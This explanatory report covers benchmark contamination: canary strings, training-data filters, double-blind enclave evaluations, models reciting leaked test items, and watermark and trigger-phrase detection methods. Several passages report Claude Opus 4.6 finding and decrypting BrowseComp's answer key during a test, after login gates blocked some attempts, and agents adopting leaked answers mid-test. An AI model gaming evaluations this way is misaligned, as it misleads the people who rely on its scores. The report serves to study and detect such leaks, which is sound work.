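1. **Someone posts questions or answers in readable form.** This has happened. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that benchmark answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. One file on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, lists MM-BrowseComp questions beside plain-text answers. A no-derivatives licence would forbid such copies, but the MMBrowseComp page lists the MIT licence, which allows people to modify and redistribute the material.
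2. **The copy does not include the canary.** This is likely, though it is not clear how often it happens. Once a file is decrypted, its readers no longer need the key. BrowseComp-V3 shows a sample of its decrypted output with an identifier, a question, an answer and metadata, and no canary among them. An author who quotes one question in a paper has even less reason to include it.
3. **A crawler collects the copy.** Crawlers routinely collect papers, blogs and code repositories. Jacovi and colleagues recommend treating any test data that a crawler can reach as compromised, which is a sensible precaution but not evidence that a crawler took a particular page.
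4. **A string filter lets the copy through.** This follows from how the filter works.
5. **A developer trains a model on the copy.** For BrowseComp, this step is an inference. Anthropic's statement concerns answers that a model can find in search results during a test, which shows that readable copies exist but not that anyone has trained on them.

Leaks during a test can have a small effect on the score. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in a run of BrowseComp in which several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together. When it blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems, the system still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. This result is little evidence about leaks into training data, which a developer cannot undo by blocking a web page.

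A content filter can catch a copy that has lost its canary. To build one for an encrypted benchmark, the developer first has to decrypt the items to get the text to search for, which is a good reason to publish the key. But a content filter can miss reworded questions. Jacovi and colleagues note that exact matching misses slightly altered items, and that looser matching takes a lot of computation on a large collection of documents.

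### Barriers against scrapers

A publisher can make a dataset harder to scrape in several ways, most of which Jacovi and colleagues discuss.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compression without a password | Crawlers that cannot unpack files | Crawlers that unpack files automatically |
| Encryption with a published key | Crawlers that only copy text | Anyone who finds and uses the key |
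| A request on the web page not to crawl it | Crawlers that obey such requests | All other crawlers, and people |
| A gated repository, which only approved users can open | Crawlers and visitors without approval | Approved users who post the data elsewhere |
| A website that asks for the key at every viewing | Crawlers that copy the displayed page | Anyone who enters the key |

Of these, gated repositories offer the most protection against a capable program, because they control who receives the file. According to flyingpenguin's summary of the Claude Opus 4.6 incident, login requirements blocked six attempts to reach the data, while the encryption did not stop the model from reading the answers. However, a gate is less convenient for researchers and protects only the copies behind it. The Decoder reports that the model eventually used a second copy on Hugging Face, after its web tool could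 not process the original file's format.

A publisher also has to decide which parts of each item to encrypt. BrowseComp-V3's guide labels only the question and answer as encrypted, but the same record also contains sub-goals and a "trajectory", presumably the route to the answer. If these are readable, a crawler could collect parts of the solution even though the answer is encrypted.

### Double-blind evaluation

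All these measures are for items published on the internet. A publisher can instead keep the items private by running the test in a closed environment. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, for example, offers to test AI models on data that their developers have not seen. But the owner of a commercial model may not want to hand it to a tester, and a tester who sends the questions to the owner loses control of them.

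Double-blind evaluation, which uses a sealed hardware enclave, is meant to solve both problems. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a pilot at Google DeepMind on August 27, 2026. A technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, describes how it works:

1. The model's owner or the evaluator starts the enclave on a cloud service. Whoever starts it can also switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
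2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software running inside it. Each side compares this with the hash of the software it expects.
3. The owner uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and both upload the programs needed to run the test.
4. Each side reviews the other's programs. A side may black out confidential parts if the enclave can guarantee that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
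5. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

For the check in step 2, each side sends the enclave a new value (a nonce) and requires the signed report to include it, so that a dishonest host cannot hide a software change by presenting an old report.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in a local context.

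OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the software, says in its announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could not see the model's responses either. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. That trial tested the software without putting either side's private material at risk.

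The pilot still required considerable trust in Google. The enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Google owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the evaluators were relying on one part of the company to keep their questions from another. According to the technical report, Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and the evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran the model. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. The pilot shows that such a test is practical, but an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have reason to ask for more assurance.

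The extra computation is less than 5%. According to the technical report, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

The items are unpublished, so crawlers have no public file to collect. A canary in the private set could still reveal a leak if it appeared elsewhere. But outsiders cannot check the reference answers for errors, as they can with BrowseComp.

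## What trained models reveal about leaked benchmarks

Outsiders rarely see a company's training data, so they look for leaked benchmarks in the model's output. The quickest test is to ask the model for a canary string. A slower test is to let it write at length and check the text for real test items. Where the training data is public, researchers can search it directly.

### Models that recite the BIG-bench string

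No model should be able to reproduce the BIG-bench string, because developers were supposed to remove every document containing it from their training data, but several can. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short blog note, passed on reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from before its training as a chat assistant, had reproduced it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude Opus 3 and two models from November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though it does not describe how anyone tested Opus 4.5. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next because developers change their data and filters.

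A forum user needed only three prompts to get the correct BIG-bench canary string from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The first prompt asked what a canary string is, and the second asked whether the model knew BIG-bench's. The third suggested that the model might know the actual value and asked it to try. The user had started on Meta's own chat site but stopped using it when it ran a web search, which could have supplied the string even if it wasn't in the model's training data.

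Reproducing the canary once is enough to show that a model saw it in training, because a long random string is practically impossible to guess. A failure is much harder to interpret. When the same user asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, about "BIG-BENCH", the model described a nonexistent benchmark and made up a short hexadecimal number. When the user wrote "BIG-bench", with the official capitalisation, the model usually recognised the benchmark but still gave the wrong purpose for the canary.

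A model can also fail to reproduce the canary string because it saw the string too rarely to memorise it, or because its developer trained it not to repeat such strings. A model could also learn the benchmark items without the canary if its developer deleted the string from each document and kept the rest, or if the training data included copies that never had the string.

Reciting the canary string does not prove that a model saw test items, because papers, blog posts and other benchmarks also quote it. jmason.ie nonetheless concludes that the developers "were training on the test data". There is better evidence of this for GPT-4-base than the canary. When tested on 19 BIG-bench tasks, the model recalled large portions of the code for four of them: a set of visual puzzles, simple arithmetic, a measure of social bias and a task about persuasion. The canary could not have identified those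 four, because every task carries the same one.

### The dispute over Gemini 3

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post, reported that Gemini 3 Pro reliably outputs the BIG-bench canary string, and concluded that Google had "likely trained on a broad set of benchmark data". The post also said that the model often mistakes ordinary requests for tests, but this could have many causes, so it is weak evidence of a leak.

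Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that the company filters by benchmark text rather than by canary string. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore reproduce the canary even if Google's filter worked perfectly.

Suppose the web has three pages about a benchmark. The first is the original file, with the items and the canary. The second is a homework site that copied the items without the canary. The third is a blog post that quotes the canary but no items. The table shows what a model could learn if each filter worked perfectly.

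| Filter | Pages left | Could the model learn the canary? | Could it learn the items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Yes | Yes |
| Content filter | Blog post | Yes | No |
| String filter | Homework site | No | Yes |
| Both | None | No | No |

Reciting the canary is not a reliable sign of contamination, because a model trained with a content filter can recite it and still be clean, while a model trained with a string filter can be contaminated and unable to recite it. Gemini's recitation therefore confirms what Orr said about the string but doesn't show whether the model was trained on any test items.

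The critics have a stronger case when they question how complete the content filter is. The commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini admits that it is "not perfect" but calls it "pretty good". Google could settle much of the argument by publishing which benchmarks it filters and how many documents it removes. Adding a string filter would have little downside beyond losing some ordinary discussions of AI testing.

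### Filtering at Anthropic

Claude Opus 4.5 is a more puzzling case, because its developer does filter by canary string. In the system card for the model, a technical report published at its release, Anthropic describes three filters:

1. An exact filter removes any document that contains at least five question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, word for word.
2. An approximate filter, for longer items, compares runs of 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words). It removes documents in which more than 40% of the runs overlap with a benchmark.
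3. A string filter removes documents that contain the BIG-bench canary or one from the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. Sometimes it removes a whole collection of related documents.

Each filter misses some benchmark material. The first lets through a blog post that discusses four multiple-choice questions. The second fails if somebody changes one token in every 20, because no run of 20 tokens then stays intact. The third misses copies without the canary string, and probably also copies in which a line break or a missing hyphen has altered it.

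An altered canary might explain how Opus 4.5 learned the string, since Anthropic says that unusual formatting lets some evaluation documents get past its filters. But this explanation is a guess, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that the company's public statements are not detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

Anthropic's staff searched the filtered training data for fragments of the benchmarks they report on. They found little contamination for many of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. But the data still contained reworded questions, official solutions and other models' answers for AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

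Anthropic gives an example of what this may have done. One AIME problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of that probability in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but it then wrote 237, the correct answer.

Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorisation. The transcript is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the working contains only one error. The model reached 27,904 and then wrongly subtracted 1. Without the subtraction, the fraction reduces to 109/128, which gives 237. The model may have corrected the error without writing that down. But memorisation is still the more likely explanation, since Anthropic also found AIME material in the training data.

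Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME and warns that contamination may have inflated it. The competition took place in February 2025, and the model's web data runs to May of that year.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark writers put canary strings in their tests, and that people who publish models' answers include them there too. This would help most with reworded questions, which a string filter can still remove if the canary is on the same page.

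### Test items that models write out in full

A model that writes out a test item with its answer provides much more direct evidence of a leak than a canary does. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for such items in four base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no chat training.

Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by a new question. The model continues the text with an answer, and the testing program stops it there. In this study, the program let the model keep writing up to a length limit. A base model normally then makes up more questions of the same kind, but some of the models tested instead wrote real items from the same test, no part of which was in the prompt.

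For example, the researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval. The model answered it, then wrote out the next four problems in order, each with its official solution. It also reproduced a typo, "examble". The order suggests that Baidu's training data included the benchmark file or a faithful copy of it, rather than scattered quotations.

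The study counted an item as leaked only if a single generated passage contained the complete question, all the options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. It ignored differences in capitalization and spacing, but did not count paraphrases or different programs that solved the same problem. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the answer was just the final number.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. The table gives both averages and the share of items leaked from four of the benchmarks. OpenBookQA covers elementary science.

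| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

DeepSeek's model reproduced 15 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and Baidu's reproduced 158. Baidu's model has the highest ordinary average of the four models but the lowest adjusted average. GPQA ended up in Baidu's training data even though it is one of the few benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues credited with a canary string or encrypted test files.

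Marking every leaked item wrong is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. This adjustment lowered the GSM8K score of Baidu's model from 91.21% to 17.21%, which implies that the model solved about 87% of the items it never wrote out and 92% of those it did. On OpenBookQA, the rates were about 97% and 99%. Either the model is good at these tests anyway, or it had memorised many more items than it wrote out. The adjusted average is therefore a better measure of how much of the tests a model has seen than of its ability.

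The strict rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems but has its own reference solutions, so a model that has memorised the original solutions gets almost no matches there. Baidu's model scored only 6.1% on it. According to the study, a score of zero does not prove that the training data was clean.

Some matches are false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. For example, a skilled surgeon's colleague gets the "easier" cases in one sentence, and the surgeon gets the "harder" cases in the other. A model that sees one sentence in the prompt can easily write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two with few matches elsewhere, so the study does not treat these matches as leaks.

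BBH, a selection of hard tasks from BIG-bench, may have a similar problem. The four models reproduced between 0.7% and 3.9% of its items, but some items are short logical expressions made of words such as "true", "not" and "and", which a model could sometimes write by chance.

### Hidden tests for coding agents

Benchmarks for coding agents often have public tasks and hidden tests that grade the work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker to see whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had learned rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

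One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and does not mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This example is not conclusive, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for each voice and the model might have assumed them. The comparison with the previous version, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. While working normally, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on one. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six. An AI judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, so the exact numbers are less certain than the difference between the models.

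The study also tested agents on altered versions of 89 familiar programming tasks. K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have relied on memory of the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

### Searching open training data

Some training datasets are public, so researchers can search them without testing a model. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text. It covers two datasets made for training language models, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three months of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

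Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces, with a new piece starting at every word. They then calculate the share of pieces that appear anywhere in a dataset. If 34 of a question's 40 pieces appear, the share is 85%. They call an item "dirty" at 80% or more, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "clean" below 20%. The pieces can come from different documents, so a question made of stock phrases could get a high share even if the whole question never appears in the dataset.

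Of 24 widely used benchmarks, 12 had more than trivial contamination. The worst was SQuAD, a reading test, with up to 40%. For most benchmarks, the researchers searched for the questions, and they report that a large majority of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

The SQuAD figure may overstate how many questions leaked, because for reading tests the researchers searched for the passage rather than the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in almost every large collection of web text, so a match may mean only that the dataset includes the Wikipedia article. Training on the article can still help a model, but much less than training on the questions with their answers.

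A match in Common Crawl also does not prove that any particular model trained on the page, because developers filter the archive before using it. A match in the Pile or DCLM-baseline is stronger evidence that models trained on those datasets saw the page.

Researchers could use the same index to retrieve every document that contains the BIG-bench canary string and check how many also contain test items. For these datasets, that would show how often a model could learn the canary without learning any of the test.

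### Answers found during a test

A model that can search the web may find an answer during the test even if its training data was clean. Filtering the training data cannot prevent this, and asking the model for a canary string would not detect it.

Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the BrowseComp benchmark's answer key in an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the event as a hazard because it harmed nobody but suggests that models might get around restrictions elsewhere.

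In the run with several copies of the model, Anthropic reran the 11 questions that an improved detection method had flagged, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%.

For a separate run with a single copy, Anthropic was stricter. It marked three newly found cases wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning questions measures ability better, but it also gives the model another chance at questions it might have failed the first time.

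Both corrections depend on finding the cases, and Anthropic's first method had missed all of these. For Humanity's Last Exam, the company blocks known sources of leaks, has another model read every transcript, and checks the flagged ones by hand. The improved method still found three more cases on that benchmark later.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the problem on six sets of medical questions and distinguished three levels of exposure. In the mildest, a search returns links to the benchmark or to exam websites. In the next, the agent opens a page with the question or its source text but not the answer. In the most serious, the page has both the question and the answer.

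They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba. It found pages with the answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, but for fewer than 1% in MedXpertQA, a harder one. Older tests have had more time to spread through exam-preparation sites and forums. In one case the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework website, and dropped its own reasoning to adopt it.

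Finding an answer usually led to a correct response. On MedMCQA, the agent got 97.5% of the questions right when it had found the answer but no separate page with the question alone. On MedXpertQA, it got 72.7% right in the same situation, or 16 of 22 questions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure is less certain than the count of leaks, because it comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of them. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where no search returned a benchmark link, 20.8%. This comparison assumes that questions with and without such links are equally difficult. On MedMCQA, the agent scored lower overall (87.3%) than on the questions without such links (90.2%). It may search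 longer on hard questions and so find more benchmark pages.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, also visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical exams.

Wang and colleagues recommend running tests in a closed environment and publishing the agent's searches. With a published search record, others can identify a leaked page, block it and repeat the question, as Anthropic did. A developer who finds the same page in a model's training data would have to retrain the model without it to make the equivalent check.

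## Experiments with random signals planted in test sets

Outsiders who test a commercial model for leaked benchmarks can rarely check whether their results are right. Researchers avoid this problem by contaminating a model on purpose. They plant a random signal in a test set, train a model on that set, and check whether the signal appears in the model's output. They can then run the same check on models that weren't trained on the set to see how often it gives a false alarm.

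### Trigger phrases with random answers

Banks hide dye packs among banknotes, and the dye stains the money if a robber takes it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, apply the idea to benchmarks:

1. The publisher writes several trigger phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!" and "Go with your gut feeling."
2. For each phrase, the publisher draws one answer option at random. Say that "Find the hidden gem!" gets C.
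3. The publisher adds this phrase to a few dozen questions and lists C as the correct answer to all of them, whatever the real answers are.
4. To check a model later, the publisher asks it these questions and notes its most frequent answer. If that answer is C, the phrase counts as a match.
5. The publisher does the same for the other phrases and counts the matches.

The random draw makes it possible to calculate the false positive rate. A clean model may have habits, such as choosing C whenever it is unsure, and a phrase may even push it towards a particular answer. But the publisher's draw had no influence on those habits. With K options, each phrase therefore matches with probability 1/K. The publisher draws an option separately for each phrase, so the matches are also independent of one another. For a clean model, the number of matches among B phrases follows the binomial distribution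 with B trials and probability 1/K, or Binomial(B, 1/K) for short. The probability of exactly i matches is

C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i),

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. Adding up the terms from m to B gives the probability of at least m matches.

With eight phrases and ten options for each, a clean model gets exactly seven matches with probability 8 × 0.1^7 × 0.9, and all eight with probability 0.1^8. The probability of at least seven matches is therefore 0.00000073, or 0.000073%. This holds for any clean model, regardless of its design or ability.

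### One trigger or eight

Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with seven to eight billion parameters each: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Gemma. They used MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge with ten options per question, tasks from BIG-Bench-Hard (BBH) with seven options, and Alpaca, a set of instructions with open-ended answers. Because Alpaca has no answer options, the researchers used ten ways of beginning a reply instead, such as "I love questions like this!"

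The researchers replaced a tenth of each test set with trigger questions, then fine-tuned the models (trained the finished models a little further) with one pass through the modified sets. In a trial run, a single pass raised Llama-2's score on MMLU-Pro questions from 16.1% to 47.5%.

The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro. The last column gives the false positive rate of a rule that flags all five contaminated models and leaves most clean models unflagged.

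| Triggers | Matches in the five contaminated models | Matches in the five clean models | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in all five | 1 in two models, 0 in three | 10% |
| 2 | 2 in all five | 1 in three models, 0 in two | 1% |
| 4 | 4 in all five | 1 in two models, 0 in three | 0.01% |
| 6 | 6 in all five | 1 in one model, 0 in four | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 8 in four models, 7 in one | 1 in four models, 0 in one | 0.000073% |

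With a single trigger, two of the five clean models, Qwen and Mistral, also matched the target answer, so a publisher who relied on one trigger would have accused them of contamination. Clean Qwen gave the target answer to only 16% of the trigger questions, but with ten options that was enough to make that answer the most frequent.

With eight triggers, no clean model matched more than one, and every contaminated model matched at least seven. Increasing the number of triggers from six to eight barely lowered the false positive rate, because the contaminated Llama-3.1 matched only seven. On BBH, all five contaminated models matched all eight triggers, which a clean model would have a 0.000017% chance of doing.

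Contamination was harder to detect with Alpaca, where contaminated Llama-2 matched only four of six triggers (a false positive rate of 0.127%) and four of eight. Cheng and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.02% for the second result, but their formula gives 0.502%, so they seem to have misplaced the decimal point.

### Repetition and independence

In DyePack, many questions share each trigger phrase. The published percentages imply that MMLU-Pro had about 413 trigger questions, or about 50 per trigger when there were eight triggers. In one pass through the data, a model was therefore trained on each question once but on each trigger about 50 times, always with the same answer. A model did not have to learn the answer perfectly to match a trigger. With two triggers, contaminated Qwen gave the target answer to 77% of the trigger questions and still matched both.

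The publisher does, however, have to draw a separate target answer for each phrase. If the publisher drew C once and used it for all eight phrases, a clean model that usually defaults to C would match all eight. The false positive rate could then be as high as 10% again, even with eight phrases.

A small benchmark cannot have both many trigger phrases and many questions for each phrase. If a tenth of a 200-question benchmark consists of trigger questions, those 20 questions allow ten for each of two phrases, but only two or three for each of eight. Cheng and colleagues tried 21 subsets of MMLU-Pro and found that small subsets usually did better with few trigger phrases and large ones with more.

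In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) gave every item its own random answer instead. Each of 2,048 programming tasks shows an arbitrary code and four values, and only a private list records which value belongs to the code. A model that has not seen the answers can only guess, so it gets about 25% right. Singh fine-tuned models on the answers to half of the tasks, repeating each answer 64 times, and trained a second set of models on the other half. Models got 28% to 36% right on tasks whose answers they had trained on, and about 25% on the rest.

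One correct answer in Singh's test is weak evidence of contamination, since an uncontaminated model gets a quarter of them right by luck. But the average over 1,024 tasks was clearly above chance for both models and both programming languages tested. The gap would probably have been larger if Singh had not scaled the changes from fine-tuning down to between 28% and 44% of full strength.

Trigger questions also complicate scoring. On MMLU-Pro, a model that answered everything correctly would be marked wrong on about 9% of questions, because a tenth of the questions have a random answer in the key and nine in ten of those answers are false. The publisher could tell users which questions to exclude from scoring, but a developer could then exclude them from the training data too. A dishonest developer could also look for them by searching the file for repeated phrases. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge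 that they cannot guarantee catching every contaminated model.

### Watermarks in the wording of questions

A publisher can also hide a signal in the questions without giving any of them a false answer. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a language model rephrase each question while a program influenced its choice of words.

Before each new token, the program hashes a secret key with the previous two tokens and uses the result to seed a pseudo-random generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the program makes the green tokens more likely. One ARC-Easy question, rephrased with this watermark, became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" About 73% of its tokens are green, compared with 47% in a version rephrased without the watermark.

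To test a model, the publisher feeds it the rephrased questions and records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each position. About half of these tokens should be green if the model has not trained on the questions. Training on them should raise that share slightly, because the model learns some of their wording.

Using one key for all the questions in a benchmark does no harm here, because the hash also includes the preceding tokens, which gives nearly every position its own random division into green and red tokens. Sander and colleagues also count each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once, so that a stock phrase does not count as new evidence each time it appears.

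They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. In 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps, they replaced the ordinary text with three watermarked benchmarks. The table shows how much the scores rose and how strong the evidence of contamination was. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would produce at least as many green predictions.

| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
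|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p < 10^-12 |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10^-12 | +24.9 points, p < 10^-12 | +23.5 points, p < 10^-12 |

After 16 contaminated steps, about 53% of the predictions on ARC-Easy were green. Such a small bias would go unnoticed in 100 predictions, but over 47,000 it has a p-value of about 10^-39. Short benchmarks provide fewer predictions, which is why the result for ARC-Challenge after four steps was inconclusive even though the score had already risen.

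Sander and colleagues wrongly describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is clean. Even among clean models, about one in 1,000 will get a p-value below 0.001 by chance.

On ARC-Easy, the rephrased versions ranked existing models in the same order as the original. On MMLU, one small model's score rose from 38% to 42%, but it rose similarly when the researchers rephrased the questions without a watermark. Some questions, especially in mathematics, stopped making sense, and the publisher would have to find and repair them. The test also requires access to the model's predictions for each token, which companies often do not provide. A developer could evade it by rephrasing the questions again or by training only on the answers.

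### A watermark made of word pairs

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a watermark that can be detected using only the text that a model writes. The secret key is a random list of 250 pairs of fairly common words from the benchmark. GPT-5 edits the questions so that the two words of a pair appear together more often. In one question, it changed "Which activity would help protect" to "Which action by people on the planet would help protect", because "people" and "planet" were each paired with a word already in the question.

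To test a model, the researchers ask it 20,000 times to make up a question. They count how many of the 250 secret pairs appear together more often in these questions than in the original benchmark, and compare that share with the share for all the other possible pairs. If 10% of all pairs appear together more often, about 25 of the secret pairs should do so by chance, and 45 would be very unlikely.

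The false positive guarantee works the same way as DyePack's. A clean model's output does not depend on which pairs the publisher drew, so the secret pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. The count therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Huang and colleagues also checked two clean models with 1,000 random keys, and the false alarm rate was generally at or below the level they had set.

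They fine-tuned four models with two to nine billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, going through the data three times. They detected the watermark at the 5% significance level in 58 of 60 runs. TRACE, an earlier method that also needs only generated text, succeeded in 36.

The signal weakened when the researchers mixed the questions with abstracts of scientific papers. When the ARC-Challenge questions made up 3.3% of the training tokens, the typical result was significant at the 5% level for all four models. At 1.6% it was significant for three models, and at 0.7% for only the two larger ones.

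The edits are lighter than a complete rephrasing, but they still damage some questions. An AI judge found that 96% of the MMLU questions kept their correct answer, so about 40 of the 1,000 may have lost it. With the watermark of Sander and colleagues, 82% kept theirs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the older method requires influencing the rephrasing model's choice of tokens. Outside users cannot do this with GPT-5, so the older method had to use a much weaker model.

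### Why STAMP flagged clean models

Huang and colleagues also found a serious problem with STAMP, a test that Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi proposed in 2025. To use STAMP, a publisher has a model rephrase the whole benchmark several times, each time with a different watermark key, then releases one version and keeps the others private. If a model later assigns higher probabilities to the released version than to the private ones, this is supposed to show that it trained on that version.

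To measure the false positive rate, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of keys and ran the test on clean models. At a threshold that should have produced 5% false positives, the test flagged clean models up to 15.8% of the time on MMLU. STAMP's original procedure also limits the influence of extreme values, and with this step the false positive rate was too high for every model and dataset they tried.

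STAMP compares the versions question by question and treats 1,000 questions as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, but all the questions in a version share one key. A key might happen to favour slightly more common words, for example, and any model would then assign higher probabilities to that version. If the released version has such a key, most of its questions will get higher probabilities for the same reason, so they are not independent evidence.

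A publisher could probably fix this by making a separate random choice for each question about which version to release. The chance effects would then differ from question to question and largely cancel out. Huang and colleagues did not test this remedy. They are promoting a rival method, but anyone with a clean model can repeat their check.

### How many repetitions a model needs

All these methods depend on how often a random signal must appear in a model's training data before it can be detected. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) gives an early estimate. Wei and colleagues used hashes already present on web pages, which work as well as random strings for this purpose. They could reliably detect these hashes in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, if the hashes had appeared at least 90 times in its training data. They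 also found that a signal becomes weaker as the dataset grows, but that a larger model can make up for this.

The threshold of 90 does not apply generally. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and planted material for ten experiments in the same run. One experiment compared canaries that appeared between one and 16 times. Canaries containing rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by model-written text and then random tokens. The measured leakage of a rare-token canary doubled when it appeared 16 times instead of once. A publisher may therefore gain more from choosing unusual tokens than from adding a few copies.

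Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted benchmark questions with their answers. Four repetitions raised the score by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, four contaminated steps raised scores by three to five points, and 16 raised them by 18 to 25. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but one likely reason Bordt and Pawelczyk needed more repetitions for a similar gain is that their model trained on about 20 times as much other text and forgot more.

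A model needs to see a test problem more times to write out a long solution than to pick a multiple-choice answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch with up to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a mathematics competition benchmark. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test problems, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. Those 100 copies made up about 2% of all training tokens for the largest model, which had 344 million parameters, and about 20% for the smallest, shares that accidental leaks rarely reach.

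However, even a single copy made the official solutions noticeably more probable. A check that measures probabilities can therefore detect a leak before the model can recite anything. This is a reason to compare a canary with decoys, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that this comparison also controls the false positive rate.

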